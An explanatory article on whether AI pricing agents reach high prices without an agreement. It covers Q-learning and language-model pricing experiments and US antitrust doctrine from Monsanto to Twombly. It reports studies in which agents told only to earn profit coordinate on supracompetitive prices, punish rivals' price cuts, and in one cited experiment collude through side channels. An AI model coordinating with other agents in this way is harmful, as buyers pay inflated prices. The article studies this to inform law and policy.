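# Legal liability when AI pricing agents reach high prices without an agreement

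## What does it mean for pricing agents to raise prices without an agreement?

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set or recommend prices. The software may follow instructions a programmer fixed in advance or learn from past data, a distinction that Morrison, Issar and Houghtlin draw in a survey for the legal publication Westlaw Today. Airlines and hotels have used such software for decades. David Fisher of the American Antitrust Institute writes in *Tacit Agreements to Collude*, a 2025 article for the magazine Antitrust, that its use has grown steeply over the last twelve years, most notably on online platforms and in housing, ride sharing and online retail. Fisher adds that businesses are increasingly using agents built on large language models because they cost much less than other models.

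Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, took shape around sellers who agree to raise prices. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) gives the example of two merchants in one town who, unhappy with their thin profits, meet in a tavern and discuss raising their prices together. In that example, banning the deal keeps prices low. But two pricing programs, each set to earn money for a different seller, can reach the same high price without any meeting or message. Customers then pay the high price even though nobody has made the agreement that the law forbids.

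### Whose wishes the agent serves

A pricing agent is software that sets prices on a seller's behalf. Economists call the seller the agent's principal, meaning the one who delegates the task. The agent's objective is whatever its makers or owner train it or tell it to maximise, through a reward during training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or written instructions. These instructions can be very short. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) uses a prompt that tells a language model it will receive past price and profit data and that its top priority is to "set prices which maximizes the user's profit in the long ...".

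Alignment has several meanings in writing about AI. Here it has the narrow meaning that an agent does what its owner wants. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call this direct alignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whether or not it imposes costs on other people. They contrast it with social alignment, which counts the welfare of everybody the system affects. The narrow sense is common. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for example, defines an AI as aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. *Aligned with Whom?* points out that this definition allows for an operator who wants something harmful to others. A preference-aligned pricing agent is therefore one whose training or instructions direct it toward what its owner wants, usually profit.

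Buyers pay the high price, and they are not the pricing agent's principals. Aligning the agent better with its owner cannot remove their loss, because the loss is not a malfunction. Korinek and Balwit give a parallel case in which a recommendation model maximises engagement on a social network and political polarisation rises sharply. Debugging would not help there either, because the model is doing exactly what its operator intended.

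*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives may still produce disastrous outcomes together. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) likewise argues that "alignment does not compose", but concedes that none of the experiments it reviews establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Pricing avoids this problem because profit is a number, so one can specify a market in which both agents serve their owners perfectly and then work out what happens to everybody else.

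### Two sellers and no promise

Suppose two sellers offer similar but not identical goods and have no costs. In each round both choose a price at the same moment, and each then sells

12 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price)

units. Raising one's own price loses customers, some of them to the rival; a rise in the rival's price brings some over. Profit is price times units sold. A little calculus gives the price that earns a seller the most in one round when it takes the rival's price as fixed: 3 plus a quarter of the rival's price.

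If the rival charges 4, the best reply is 3 + 1 = 4, so when both charge 4, neither can gain by changing its own price alone. This is called a one-shot Nash equilibrium, and the price at it is the competitive price. The competitive price can be above cost. Here it leaves each seller a healthy profit because the goods differ and a small price rise does not drive every customer away. Any price above the competitive price is supracompetitive. A single owner of both businesses would charge 6 for each good, which maximises their combined profit.

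| Prices | Units sold | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 8 and 8 | 32 and 32 |
| 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 | 36 and 36 |
| 4.5 and 6 | 9 and 4.5 | 40.5 and 27 |

Raising the price from 4 to 6 earns the sellers a combined 8 more per round but leaves buyers 28 worse off. Buyers pay 2 extra on each of the 12 units they still buy, for a total of 24, and lose another 4 by giving up 4 units that were worth an average of 1 more to them than the old price. The high price is therefore not just a transfer from buyers to sellers, since buyers lose 20 more than sellers gain.

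The last row of the table shows why a price of 6 looks hard to sustain. A seller whose rival charges 6 does best by charging 3 + 6/4 = 4.5, which earns it 40.5 instead of the 36 it would earn by matching that price. In a market that lasted one round, both sellers would have this reason to undercut, and the price would fall back to 4.

Markets last longer than one round, and a cut today may bring a reply tomorrow. Suppose each seller charges 6 as long as the other does, and answers any cut by charging 4 for ever after. A seller that undercuts then gains 4.5 once (40.5 against 36) and loses 4 in every later round (32 against 36). Whether the cut pays depends on how much weight later profits carry. Economists express that weight as a discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1: a profit of 1 in the next round counts as δ now, a profit of 1 two rounds ahead as δ², and so on. Keeping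 to 6 pays when

36 + 36δ + 36δ² + … ≥ 40.5 + 32δ + 32δ² + …

which simplifies to δ ≥ 4.5/8.5, or about 0.53.

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission's competition department, applies this standard method to sellers of identical goods and finds a threshold of 0.5 with two sellers and 0.67 with three. The report gives two conditions for a threat to keep prices up. First, carrying out the threat must cost a seller that cuts its price enough to deter the cut. Second, the other sellers must find it in their interest to carry it out. The return to 4 meets the second condition because 4 is each seller's best reply to 4.

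A threshold of 0.53 is easy to meet. Ivaldi and colleagues note that if money earns interest at a rate R per round, the discount factor is 1/(1 + R), so the seller in this example would have to face interest of about 89 per cent per round for undercutting to be profitable. A business that changes its prices daily and borrows at 10 per cent a year has a daily discount factor of roughly 0.9997. In such a market, impatience seldom keeps prices down. Even a seller too impatient to hold a price of 6 may hold a lower one. If both sellers charge 5, a seller that undercuts gains 1.125 once and then loses 3 a round, so a discount factor of about 0.27 is enough to sustain that price.

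The outcome depends on the patience built into the agent's objective, which may differ from the owner's. An agent that maximises profit one round at a time has a discount factor of zero and goes to 4. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found in experiments that patient agents settled above the competitive price, while short-sighted ones priced competitively. An owner with a long horizon would regard the short-sighted agent as badly aligned, since it forgoes 4 every round. In this market, better alignment can increase the harm, because a more patient agent could gain 36 for the owner while buyers lose 28.

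The inequality depends on demand for the goods, the discount factor and what each seller expects the other to do after a price cut. It does not require a promise, since a seller can form that expectation by watching past prices. Economists call it tacit collusion when prices stay high because each seller expects rivals to respond to a price cut, even though the sellers do not communicate. The word "collusion" is misleading here, and Ivaldi and colleagues remark that "tacit coordination" might be the better term from a legal perspective.

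Human sellers can also raise prices without an agreement. The Federal Judicial Center's *Antitrust Law*, a guide to Section 1 of the Sherman Act, gives the hypothetical example of four petrol stations at one crossroads, each with a large price sign and no other station within two hundred miles. One station raises its price, the owners of the other three see the sign, and each independently decides to follow. American courts call this conscious parallelism.

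The arithmetic shows that a price of 6 can last once both sellers charge it, but not that they will reach it. Charging 4 forever is also an equilibrium, and so is charging 5 if the sellers are patient enough. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory offers little guidance on which of these outcomes a given industry will reach. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained agents reach the high prices. In some experiments, agents reached supracompetitive prices even though they could not detect a rival's price cut and so could not punish it. A high price is therefore not proof of tacit collusion in the strict sense.

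Experimenters usually report results on a scale like the one in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026), which scores profit at 0 when it equals the competitive level and at 1 when it equals what a single owner of both firms would earn. With the numbers above, 32 scores 0, 34 scores 0.5, and 36 scores 1.

### The law in outline

The main American rule against price fixing is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a federal statute of 1890. Section 1 outlaws every "contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade", but courts have long read it to cover only unreasonable restraints. The Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* (2025) stresses that it applies only to agreements, so it does not cover what a seller does wholly on its own.

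Some agreements are unlawful per se, meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects. Price fixing among competitors is the standard example. According to a guide from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, the law allows no defence or justification in such cases, and prosecutors may bring criminal charges. The maximum penalties are ten years in prison for individuals and fines of $100 million for companies, or more where the gains or losses were larger.

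Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. They examine the defendant's market power and the agreement's actual effects on competition, and weigh the harm against any benefit. This analysis requires far more evidence, and the defendant may well win.

Both tests apply only after someone has shown an agreement. Two managers who agreed by telephone on a price of 6 would commit a felony. If their agents reached 6 by reacting to each other's posted prices, buyers would lose the same 28 a round, but the Supreme Court has said that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful under Section 1. Courts ask for further facts from which they can infer an agreement.

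### Pooled data, common tools and independent agents

The phrase "algorithmic collusion" covers several arrangements that raise quite different legal problems. The easy case is one in which competitors agree to fix prices and use code only to carry out the agreement. Fisher, in Antitrust, recalls that Topkins, an Amazon poster seller, did this and pleaded guilty. People mix up the arrangements in which no such agreement comes to light.

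Rivals may give their non-public data to a shared tool that recommends prices to each of them. *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, reports that customers of several Atlantic City casino hotels allege the hotels fed room prices and occupancy into a program called Rainmaker and followed its suggestions about nine times in ten, though they kept the formal power to refuse. On 29 July 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit found the claims plausible, but it was ruling on the complaint and did not find that the hotels conspired. In the example, a tool with both sellers' data could compute 6 and recommend it to both without any agent having to learn anything. Each seller would still have a reason to ignore the advice and charge 4.5, which is why the acceptance rate matters as evidence.

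Rivals may also use the same tool, or the same underlying model, without pooling their data. Each copy then works from its own client's data and public prices, and the sellers share only a vendor and a design. If the vendor wrote "charge 6, and go to 4 if the rival cuts" into every copy, two clients could both keep charging the high price of 6 without exchanging any confidential data. Each client has a contract with the vendor, but that contract alone is not an agreement with a rival. According to the law firm WSGR's review of the litigation, plaintiffs have sued over tools that pool confidential data and over tools that do not.

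In the hard case, each seller separately obtains and runs its own agent, which receives only the prices that any customer could look up. Arslan and colleagues describe nearly this situation as the threat they study. In their version, two rival firms delegate pricing to agents that each maximise their own firm's profit, nobody instructs either agent to collude, and consumers pay the resulting price. Most lawsuits so far concern shared tools, especially those that pool data, and Fisher reports no consensus on whether existing antitrust law can deal with agents that learn by themselves to avoid competition. A plaintiff in the hard case could show that the price was 6 and that each seller had bought software and instructed it to make money.

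## How do agents trained to earn profit come to keep prices high?

Much of the evidence that trained agents can reach high prices on their own comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts toward the actions that earned higher rewards. A pricing agent's reward is profit. The agent has no built-in model of how demand works or how a rival will behave.

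### A table of prices and payoffs

The standard method in these experiments is Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table. Each row is a situation, usually the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous round, and each column is a price the agent could charge now. Each entry estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation and pricing well afterwards. In the duopoly example, where the competitive price is 4 and a single owner would charge 6, suppose the agents may charge only 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 or 6. The table then has 25 rows, one for each possible pair of prices, and five columns, for a total of 125 entries.

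In each round the agent finds the row for the current situation and usually picks the price with the highest entry. Now and then it picks a price at random, which researchers call exploration. It collects its profit, sees the new pair of prices and revises the one entry it used:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × highest entry in the new row)

Here δ is the discount factor and α is the learning rate, which controls how much an entry can change in one round. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reuses the method with δ = 0.95 and α = 0.15.

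Suppose both agents charged 6 last time and the entry for charging 6 again is 600. If both charge 6 once more, the agent earns 36 and returns to the same row, so the entry becomes 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (36 + 0.95 × 600) = 600.9. With repetition, the entry rises toward 720, the discounted value of earning 36 forever. If the agent tries 4.5 instead, it earns 40.5, but if the rival tends to answer cuts with low prices, the highest entry in the new row may be only 560. The entry for 4.5 then moves toward 40.5 + 0.95 × 560 = 572.5, and the agent keeps choosing 6. The table records only that poor rounds followed price cuts and contains no plan or threat.

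*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) reports an experiment in which two such agents competed in a simulated market for similar but not identical goods. Training stopped only when the preferred price in every row had stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive rounds. Depending on the learning settings, the trained agents earned roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the profit above the competitive level that a single owner could have made. To find out what held prices up, the researchers forced one trained agent to cut its price for a single round. The other agent responded by cutting its own price, and over the following rounds both prices climbed back to about where they had started. This is a milder version of the threat in the duopoly example, because the punishment fades instead of lasting for ever.

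### Punishment or unfinished learning

Other economists doubt that such results always reflect punishment. A Q-learning agent revises an entry only when it tries that price in that situation. If it tried 4.5 a few times early on, while the rival was still pricing at random, the entry may be too low because of bad luck, and the agent won't correct it once it has stopped exploring. The agent then charges 6 because it never found out that undercutting pays. Lee (2026) reviews this dispute in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) showed that seemingly collusive prices can arise from too little exploration. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes traced the outcome to the algorithm's design, in particular to whether it learns from the profit that other prices would have earned in the same round. An agent with that information can discover the advantage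 of 4.5 without trying it.

The forced price cut is the best answer to this objection, because an agent that had failed to learn about undercutting would have no reason to retaliate. But this answer covers only the agents that Calvano and colleagues trained.

Wu and Zeevi (2026) address the dispute with proofs in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*. Each seller in their model estimates a demand curve from its own noisy sales instead of keeping a table. It then charges the price that maximises revenue on that curve, with a small random variation so that it keeps learning. An "oblivious" seller leaves rivals' prices out of the estimate, while an "informed" seller includes them.

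In the duopoly example, an oblivious seller, which ignores its rival's price, can misjudge demand. True demand is 12 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price). If the two prices had always moved together, the seller's data would fit a demand curve of 12 − (own price), for which the best price is 6. If the prices had varied independently, the same calculation would recover the true effect of the seller's own price and lead it toward 4. Wu and Zeevi prove that when oblivious sellers let their experiments fade too quickly, prices can settle anywhere in a continuous range. In their simulations, the same schedule of experiments ended near the competitive price in one run, near the collusive price in another and between the two in a third. With persistent experiments, prices converge to the competitive level.

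They also find that informed sellers earn more than oblivious ones. Sellers who choose their method freely should therefore all become informed, and high prices that come from ignorance should give way to competitive ones. But the sellers in the proof maximise one round's revenue at a time. The result therefore doesn't cover agents that give up profit now to protect later profit, which are the agents that could sustain a price of 6 by punishment.

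It matters to a lawyer whether agents keep prices high by punishing price cuts or because they have failed to learn. If they punish cuts, each seller's price depends on how its rival will react. Price records might show that reaction, and a court or regulator could try to slow it down or cut off the information the agents use to react. If the agents have failed to learn, each seller could earn an extra 4.5 a round without being punished. Buyers lose just as much, but this is hard to call coordination, and a defendant could plausibly describe it as a mistake. Better software would correct a failure to learn and bring prices down, but it might make punishment more reliable and so keep prices high.

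Field evidence is scarcer. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became available to them. Lee reports that margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted the software, but not when only one did. If the software had only helped a station follow its costs and customers, a lone adopter should have gained too. This suggests that margins rose because the programs affected each other, but it does not show whether they were punishing price cuts or had both stopped learning too soon. However, Brown and MacKay (2023) found that prices rise for all sellers even when only some of them adopt faster pricing technology.

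### Language models and the wording of an instruction

Sceptics of the Q-learning results objected that few businesses would use such agents, because they need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce text in response to written instructions, do not need separate training for each market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024; latest version August 2026), tested whether agents built on these models would also reach high prices.

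Two agents set prices for 300 rounds in the market that Calvano and colleagues built. In each round, an agent receives its cost, its own sales and profits and both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, and the notes it wrote to itself in the previous round. It does not receive the demand formula or any indication that its competitor is a program. The agents can communicate only through their prices. Their instructions make long-run profit the top priority and do not mention coordination or retaliation.

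Fish and colleagues compared two endings to these instructions, in 21 runs each, using OpenAI's GPT-4. The first repeats that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second encourages riskier experiments and adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. Prices averaged 1.69 with the second ending and were clearly higher with the first, sometimes exceeding the 1.92 that a single owner would charge. Profits with the first ending came close to the maximum. The reminder about lower prices gave the agents no new information, since agents given the first ending consistently answered yes when the researchers asked whether a lower price usually sells more.

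The researchers found the same effect in February 2026 when they repeated the profitability wording with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model from December 2025. Prices averaged 1.79 and profits averaged 27.2, compared with 22.3 at the competitive price and 33.75 for a single owner. That is about 0.43 on the scale experimenters use, where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the single owner's profit. High prices also appeared when demand fluctuated at random, when one seller had the better product and when the two agents had different instructions. In that last case, the agent with the undercutting reminder charged less and earned more than its rival, so an owner has some reason to prefer the more competitive wording as long as the other seller does not switch to it.

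To learn why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues ran a test that would be impossible with human managers. They rewound finished runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. Across 3,024 such trials, this raised prices by 0.039 on average, while sentences in favour of undercutting lowered them by 0.038. Concern about price wars therefore affects the price, but the shift is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive price and the price a single owner would charge, so other causes must account for most of the rise.

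The evidence of punishment is weaker. With the profitability wording, a rival's price cut of 0.10 was associated with a price about 0.01 lower in the next round. With the undercutting reminder, the response was about a fifth of that. The researchers consider this consistent with rewards and punishments, but a seller with no intention of punishing would also lower its price after a rival's cut. In the duopoly example, the most profitable response for a single round is to lower one's own price by a quarter of the rival's cut.

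Owners may find it hard to foresee the effect of their instructions. Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, which in theory should weaken tacit collusion. The average price hardly changed, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes. Fish and colleagues also describe a merchant who does not want to collude and, as a precaution, asks the model whether it would. When asked this in October 2024, ChatGPT answered that it would not. Several merchants could receive the same answer, instruct their agents in good faith and still end up charging high prices.

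In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had a language model rewrite the instructions shared by two pricing agents. The model did this after each series of simulated markets, using the records from that series, and Tian forbade it to turn the instructions into a channel for secret messages. After three rounds, prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its share of what a single owner would earn, but total profit did not change significantly. The rewritten instructions included advice to keep a stable discount relative to the rival and to avoid ties, and the steadier pricing carried over to markets with different demand. Both sellers used the same instructions throughout, so the result applies more directly to clients of one vendor than to sellers who each refine their own.

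### One model advising both sellers

Two sellers may also rely on the same underlying model. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses this case mathematically, using two parameters to describe the shared model. Propensity is the model's built-in leaning toward recommending a high price, and output fidelity is how closely its recommendations follow that leaning. Retraining on the sellers' results changes the propensity over time.

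The duopoly example shows in simplified form why fidelity matters. The model recommends a price of either 6 or 4 to each seller, equally often. If both charge 6, each earns 36, and if both charge 4, each earns 32. If they differ, the seller charging 4 earns 40 and the seller charging 6 earns 24. A price of 4 earns more on average when the two recommendations are independent (36 against 30), but a price of 6 earns more when they always match (36 against 32). The higher price earns more whenever the recommendations match in more than 80 per cent of rounds. Retraining that favours whichever price has earned more would then push the model toward the high price, even though neither seller has any strategy toward the other.

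Cao and Hu find a threshold of this sort in the full model. Below a critical level of fidelity, competitive pricing is the only long-run outcome. Above it, competitive and collusive pricing are both stable, and which one results depends on the model's starting point. Businesses often want the same question to produce the same answer every time, and settings that make answers more consistent also raise fidelity. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* presents a related model of personalised prices and also finds that consumers do worse as firms' algorithms become more correlated, whether through similar data or similar pre-trained models. Both results are theoretical, and neither establishes how closely a commercial pricing tool's recommendations match across its clients.

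### Training an agent's preferences directly

The language-model experiments so far left the model as its developer supplied it and changed only the instructions. An agent can also acquire its objective through fine-tuning. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o toward explicit utility functions, the formulas by which economists rank outcomes. Let V(x, y) be an agent's expected payoff when it follows strategy x and the other player follows strategy y, and let ŷ be what the agent believes the other will do. The two functions are:

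- self-interested: U(x) = V(x, ŷ)
- moral: U(x) = ½ V(x, ŷ) + ½ V(x, x)

The added term in the moral function is the payoff the agent would receive if the other player acted exactly as it does. This is a version of Kant's test of whether one could want everyone to act the same way.

Each version learned from 400 worked examples of the sequential prisoner's dilemma, a game in which a player can cooperate or take advantage of the other. None of the examples concerned prices. Lu and colleagues then placed the agents in the same simulated market, with the two instructions that Fish and colleagues had written. The table gives average prices over the last 20 of 300 rounds. The competitive price is 1.47, and a single owner would charge 1.93.

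| Agents in the market | Profitability wording | Undercutting reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Two unmodified GPT-4o agents | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Two self-interested agents | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Two moral agents | 1.64 | 1.44 |
| Self-interested agent facing a moral one | 1.66 | 1.48 |
| Moral agent facing a self-interested one | 1.68 | 1.49 |

The self-interested pair is the closest example in this literature of two pricing agents trained on a preference their makers wrote down in advance. With the profitability wording, they set prices a little over halfway between the competitive price and the price a single owner would charge. With the undercutting reminder, they priced almost exactly at the competitive level. A trained preference for profit can therefore lead to either high or competitive prices. Unmodified GPT-4o charged more than the version trained on self-interest, which suggests that part of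 its high price came from a general tendency to cooperate. It also cooperated far more often than human players did in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games.

Although the moral agents' low prices look encouraging, their utility function does not explain them. The function evaluates an action by what would happen if the other seller acted the same way, and it gives buyers no weight. In the duopoly example, two sellers who maximised it in a single round would charge 4.8, above the competitive price of 4. Lu and colleagues regard the moral agents' pricing as consistent with Kantian preferences, but by this arithmetic a seller that followed the formula would have charged more than a self-interested one. Something else about the fine-tuning probably lowered the price.

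The training was also imperfect, since the self-interested agent always cooperated when it moved first in the prisoner's dilemma, even when its own stated beliefs made cooperating a losing choice. Each average in the table comes from only three runs, so the differences between neighbouring rows could easily change with more data.

### What brings the price down

Most of these experiments pair identical agents, but competitors in a real market may well buy different ones. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested one difference between agents at a time in the same market, using a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 and ten runs for each pairing.

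| Pairing | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Larger and smaller model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% |
| Patient and short-sighted agent | 1.62 | 10% |
| One agent sees its rival's past prices, the other does not | 1.58 | 7% |
| Language model and Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Language model and Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |

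Differences in patience and information between agents cut the price increase by more than half but did not remove it. In the information experiment, the agent that could not see its rival's prices held a steady price, and the better-informed agent settled slightly below it. A difference in model size had little effect. The larger model settled early on a high price and the smaller one eventually followed, though they took more than twice as long to reach a stable price as two equal models did. Language models paired with Q-learning agents did not reach a stable price within 1,000 rounds.

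The study also reports that adding sellers brings high prices down, with increases of 36 per cent for three sellers, 11 per cent for four and 3 per cent for five. These figures understate the effect on buyers because they measure every price against 1.47, the competitive price with two sellers, and the competitive price itself falls as sellers are added. The same demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five, which makes the increases roughly 46, 23 and 15 per cent. Adding sellers does reduce the excess, but five agents still charged noticeably more than the competitive price.

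The researchers then switched to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and told the agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how. This instruction lowered the price charged by two patient agents from 2.31 to 1.04, where cost is 1 and the competitive price is 1.47. At 1.04 each seller earns only about a tenth of its competitive profit, so the agents lowered prices by serving their owners badly. In one pairing, where only one agent could see its rival's prices, the average was 1.44, close to the competitive price. Each result comes from five runs.

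The researchers doubt that firms would want to add such an instruction or that an authority could verify it. The instruction may also not work reliably. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested agents that choose quantities instead of prices, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to Lee, a written prohibition alone did not reduce collusion, but an external enforcement mechanism did. The two experiments used different markets, models and wording, so they do not show which difference mattered.

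Lee asked what happens when competitors buy from different developers. The study, dated October 2026, put four sellers in each market and gave each seller the cheapest current model from one of four developers, with reasoning set to the minimum. It tested 11 combinations, each with 20 runs of 200 rounds. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude agents captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available above the competitive level, Gemini agents 72 per cent and DeepSeek agents 24 per cent. GPT agents captured none of it because their prices drifted above the level a single owner of all four sellers would choose and never settled, so customers stopped buying.

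Mixing the models did not lower collusion on average. Compared with single-model markets of the same agents, markets that included Gemini, which opened at the highest prices, were more collusive, and those that included Claude, which lowered its prices when its rivals did, were less collusive. Of the mixed markets, only the one with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. It is therefore uncertain whether a variety of model suppliers protects buyers. The results may differ from the fragility study's because that study mixed Q-learning with a language model, which work on different principles, while Lee's four agents were all language models with the same instructions.

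In the mixed markets, the seller whose agent raised the price did not gain the most. DeepSeek agents earned the largest share of the extra profit, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini agents kept their price high while the others charged a few cents less and took Gemini's customers. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five, which fits poorly with the idea that swift punishment stops sellers from undercutting. The division of profit also complicates any rule that assigns liability by conduct, because the seller that led the price up may have profited less than some of its rivals.

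### From simulated markets to real ones

Simulations can establish some facts that a court could not. The experimenter controls every message an agent receives, so if prices rise in a market where agents have no other way to communicate, secret communication cannot be the reason. The experimenter can also rerun the same market with one sentence of the instructions changed and attribute the difference in price to that sentence. These experiments show that agents told only to earn a profit can reach high prices without an agreement, and that details not intended to raise prices can determine whether they do.

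These studies are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in real markets. Fish and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, Lee, and the fragility study all used the demand formula of Calvano and colleagues with essentially the same settings, so their agreement is largely about a single imaginary market. In that market, costs never change and no new seller enters. In a real market, an agent that sees its sales fall may be unable to tell whether a rival cut its price or the week was quiet, which makes it harder to punish rivals only when they cut prices.

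The length of the experiment may also matter. Keystone, a consultancy, ran GPT-4o and o3-mini agents in the same market for 3,000 rounds instead of 300, with eight runs for each model, and found that prices fell to the competitive level. The test was small and used different models from those of Fish and colleagues, but some of the high prices in shorter experiments may be temporary. For a shop that reprices once a day, 300 rounds last about ten months and 3,000 last more than eight years, so buyers could pay a great deal before prices fell. A seller that reprices every minute would complete 3,000 rounds in about two days.

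Simulations can also make collusion look harder than it is. Fish and colleagues deliberately left their agents no way to communicate except through prices, and they point to a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which language-model agents had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. Businesses including Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have begun to use the technology. But *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* notes that these deployments are too recent to have produced large-scale public data, so there is not yet a study of language-model agents comparable to the German petrol study.

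## When does US law treat parallel high prices as an agreement?

Courts read the words "contract", "combination" and "conspiracy" in Section 1 together as requiring some form of agreement. A buyer who proves that two sellers both charged 6 when the competitive price was 4 has proved harm, but must also prove an agreement. Most of the case law concerns what else the buyer must show to do that.

### What counts as an agreement

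The usual test for an agreement comes from *Monsanto Co. v. Spray-Rite Service Corp.* (1984). Monsanto, a weedkiller maker, dropped a discount wholesaler after other wholesalers complained about its low prices, and a jury found a price-fixing conspiracy. The Supreme Court held that complaints followed by a termination do not prove a conspiracy, because manufacturers and distributors often discuss prices for ordinary reasons. A plaintiff needs evidence that tends to exclude the possibility of independent action and that shows "a conscious commitment to a common scheme" or "a meeting of minds". The wholesaler still won, because there was evidence that Monsanto had threatened to restrict supplies to price-cutting distributors and that one of them then told Monsanto it would charge the suggested price.

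A footnote in *Monsanto* adds that a distributor does not agree to a price merely by charging it. The distributor must also have communicated its agreement, and the manufacturer must have sought that agreement. The footnote is about manufacturers and their distributors, so it does not directly govern rivals, but it shows that the Court required more than matching behaviour for an agreement.

The leading decision on parallel behaviour by rivals is the Supreme Court's *Theatre Enterprises, Inc. v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp.* (1954). The Crest, a new cinema in suburban Baltimore, asked each of the major film distributors separately for new releases, and all of them refused. The Court asked whether the refusals came from "independent decision or from an agreement, tacit or express". It held that a jury may infer an agreement from parallel behaviour, but that the behaviour is not itself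 an offence. The jury had found for the distributors, who gave business reasons for refusing, including that the Crest drew customers from less than a tenth of the area that a downtown cinema did.

Later courts quote the definition of tacit collusion from *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), a dispute over below-cost cigarettes. Justice Kennedy described it as a process, "not in itself unlawful", by which firms in a concentrated market may in effect share monopoly power (quoted by the law firm Winston & Strawn). They do so by recognising their common interests and that each firm's best price depends on what the others charge.

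Under US law, a tacit agreement is unlawful but tacit collusion is lawful. Panner (2018), in *Sorting the Collusive Goats from the Consciously Parallel Sheep*, tries to clear up the confusion between the two terms. Sellers who agree without words, by a wink and a nod, have still made an agreement. In tacit collusion, as economists use the term, no one has communicated an understanding. The distinction is clear in theory, but judges have admitted that they may be unable to apply it to evidence.

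### What a plaintiff must show, and when

A US court can dismiss an antitrust case before the plaintiff has seen any of the defendants' documents. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers sued four regional companies that allegedly controlled at least 90 per cent of local service. They alleged that each company had obstructed new competitors in its own territory and stayed out of the others' territories. The Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain enough facts to suggest that the defendants made an agreement. Parallel conduct and a bare assertion of conspiracy are not enough, because independent firms facing the same market might behave in the same way.

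At this stage, the plaintiff must allege facts that raise a reasonable expectation that discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions, will reveal evidence of an agreement. The plaintiff does not have to show that an agreement is probable. The Court set this requirement because discovery in antitrust cases is so expensive that defendants may settle weak claims to avoid it. The requirement makes it harder to sue over a pricing agent, because the agent's instructions and logs could show whether its owner had an understanding with a rival, but the plaintiff cannot demand them until it has alleged facts that suggest one.

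Souter says parallel conduct would be enough if, for example, several competitors made complex and unprecedented changes to their pricing structures at the very same time, for no other discernible reason.

A plaintiff who gets through discovery usually then faces a motion for summary judgment, in which the defendants argue that the evidence is too thin for a trial. Here the plaintiff must produce evidence that tends to rule out independent action. The facts that courts look for beyond parallel conduct are called plus factors. The Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the casino hotel decision, repeats that court's usual list and adds that it is not exhaustive:

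- a motive to enter a price-fixing conspiracy;
- action against the defendant's own interests;
- evidence implying a traditional conspiracy.

### Thirty-one price rises

*Valspar Corporation v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours and Company* (2017) shows how little weight the first two factors may carry. A handful of firms dominate the market for titanium dioxide, which has no substitutes. Valspar, a large buyer, pointed to 31 parallel price announcements over twelve years, compared with three before the alleged conspiracy began. It calculated an average overcharge of 16 per cent, or $176 million on its purchases from DuPont. Judge Hardiman, writing for a divided Third Circuit, still concluded that DuPont was entitled to win without a trial.

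Hardiman accepted that the producers had a motive to conspire, since the market was highly concentrated and hard to enter. He also accepted that prices had not followed supply and demand, which is the usual evidence of action against self-interest. He gave neither factor much weight because, in a market with few sellers, both "largely restate the phenomenon of interdependence".
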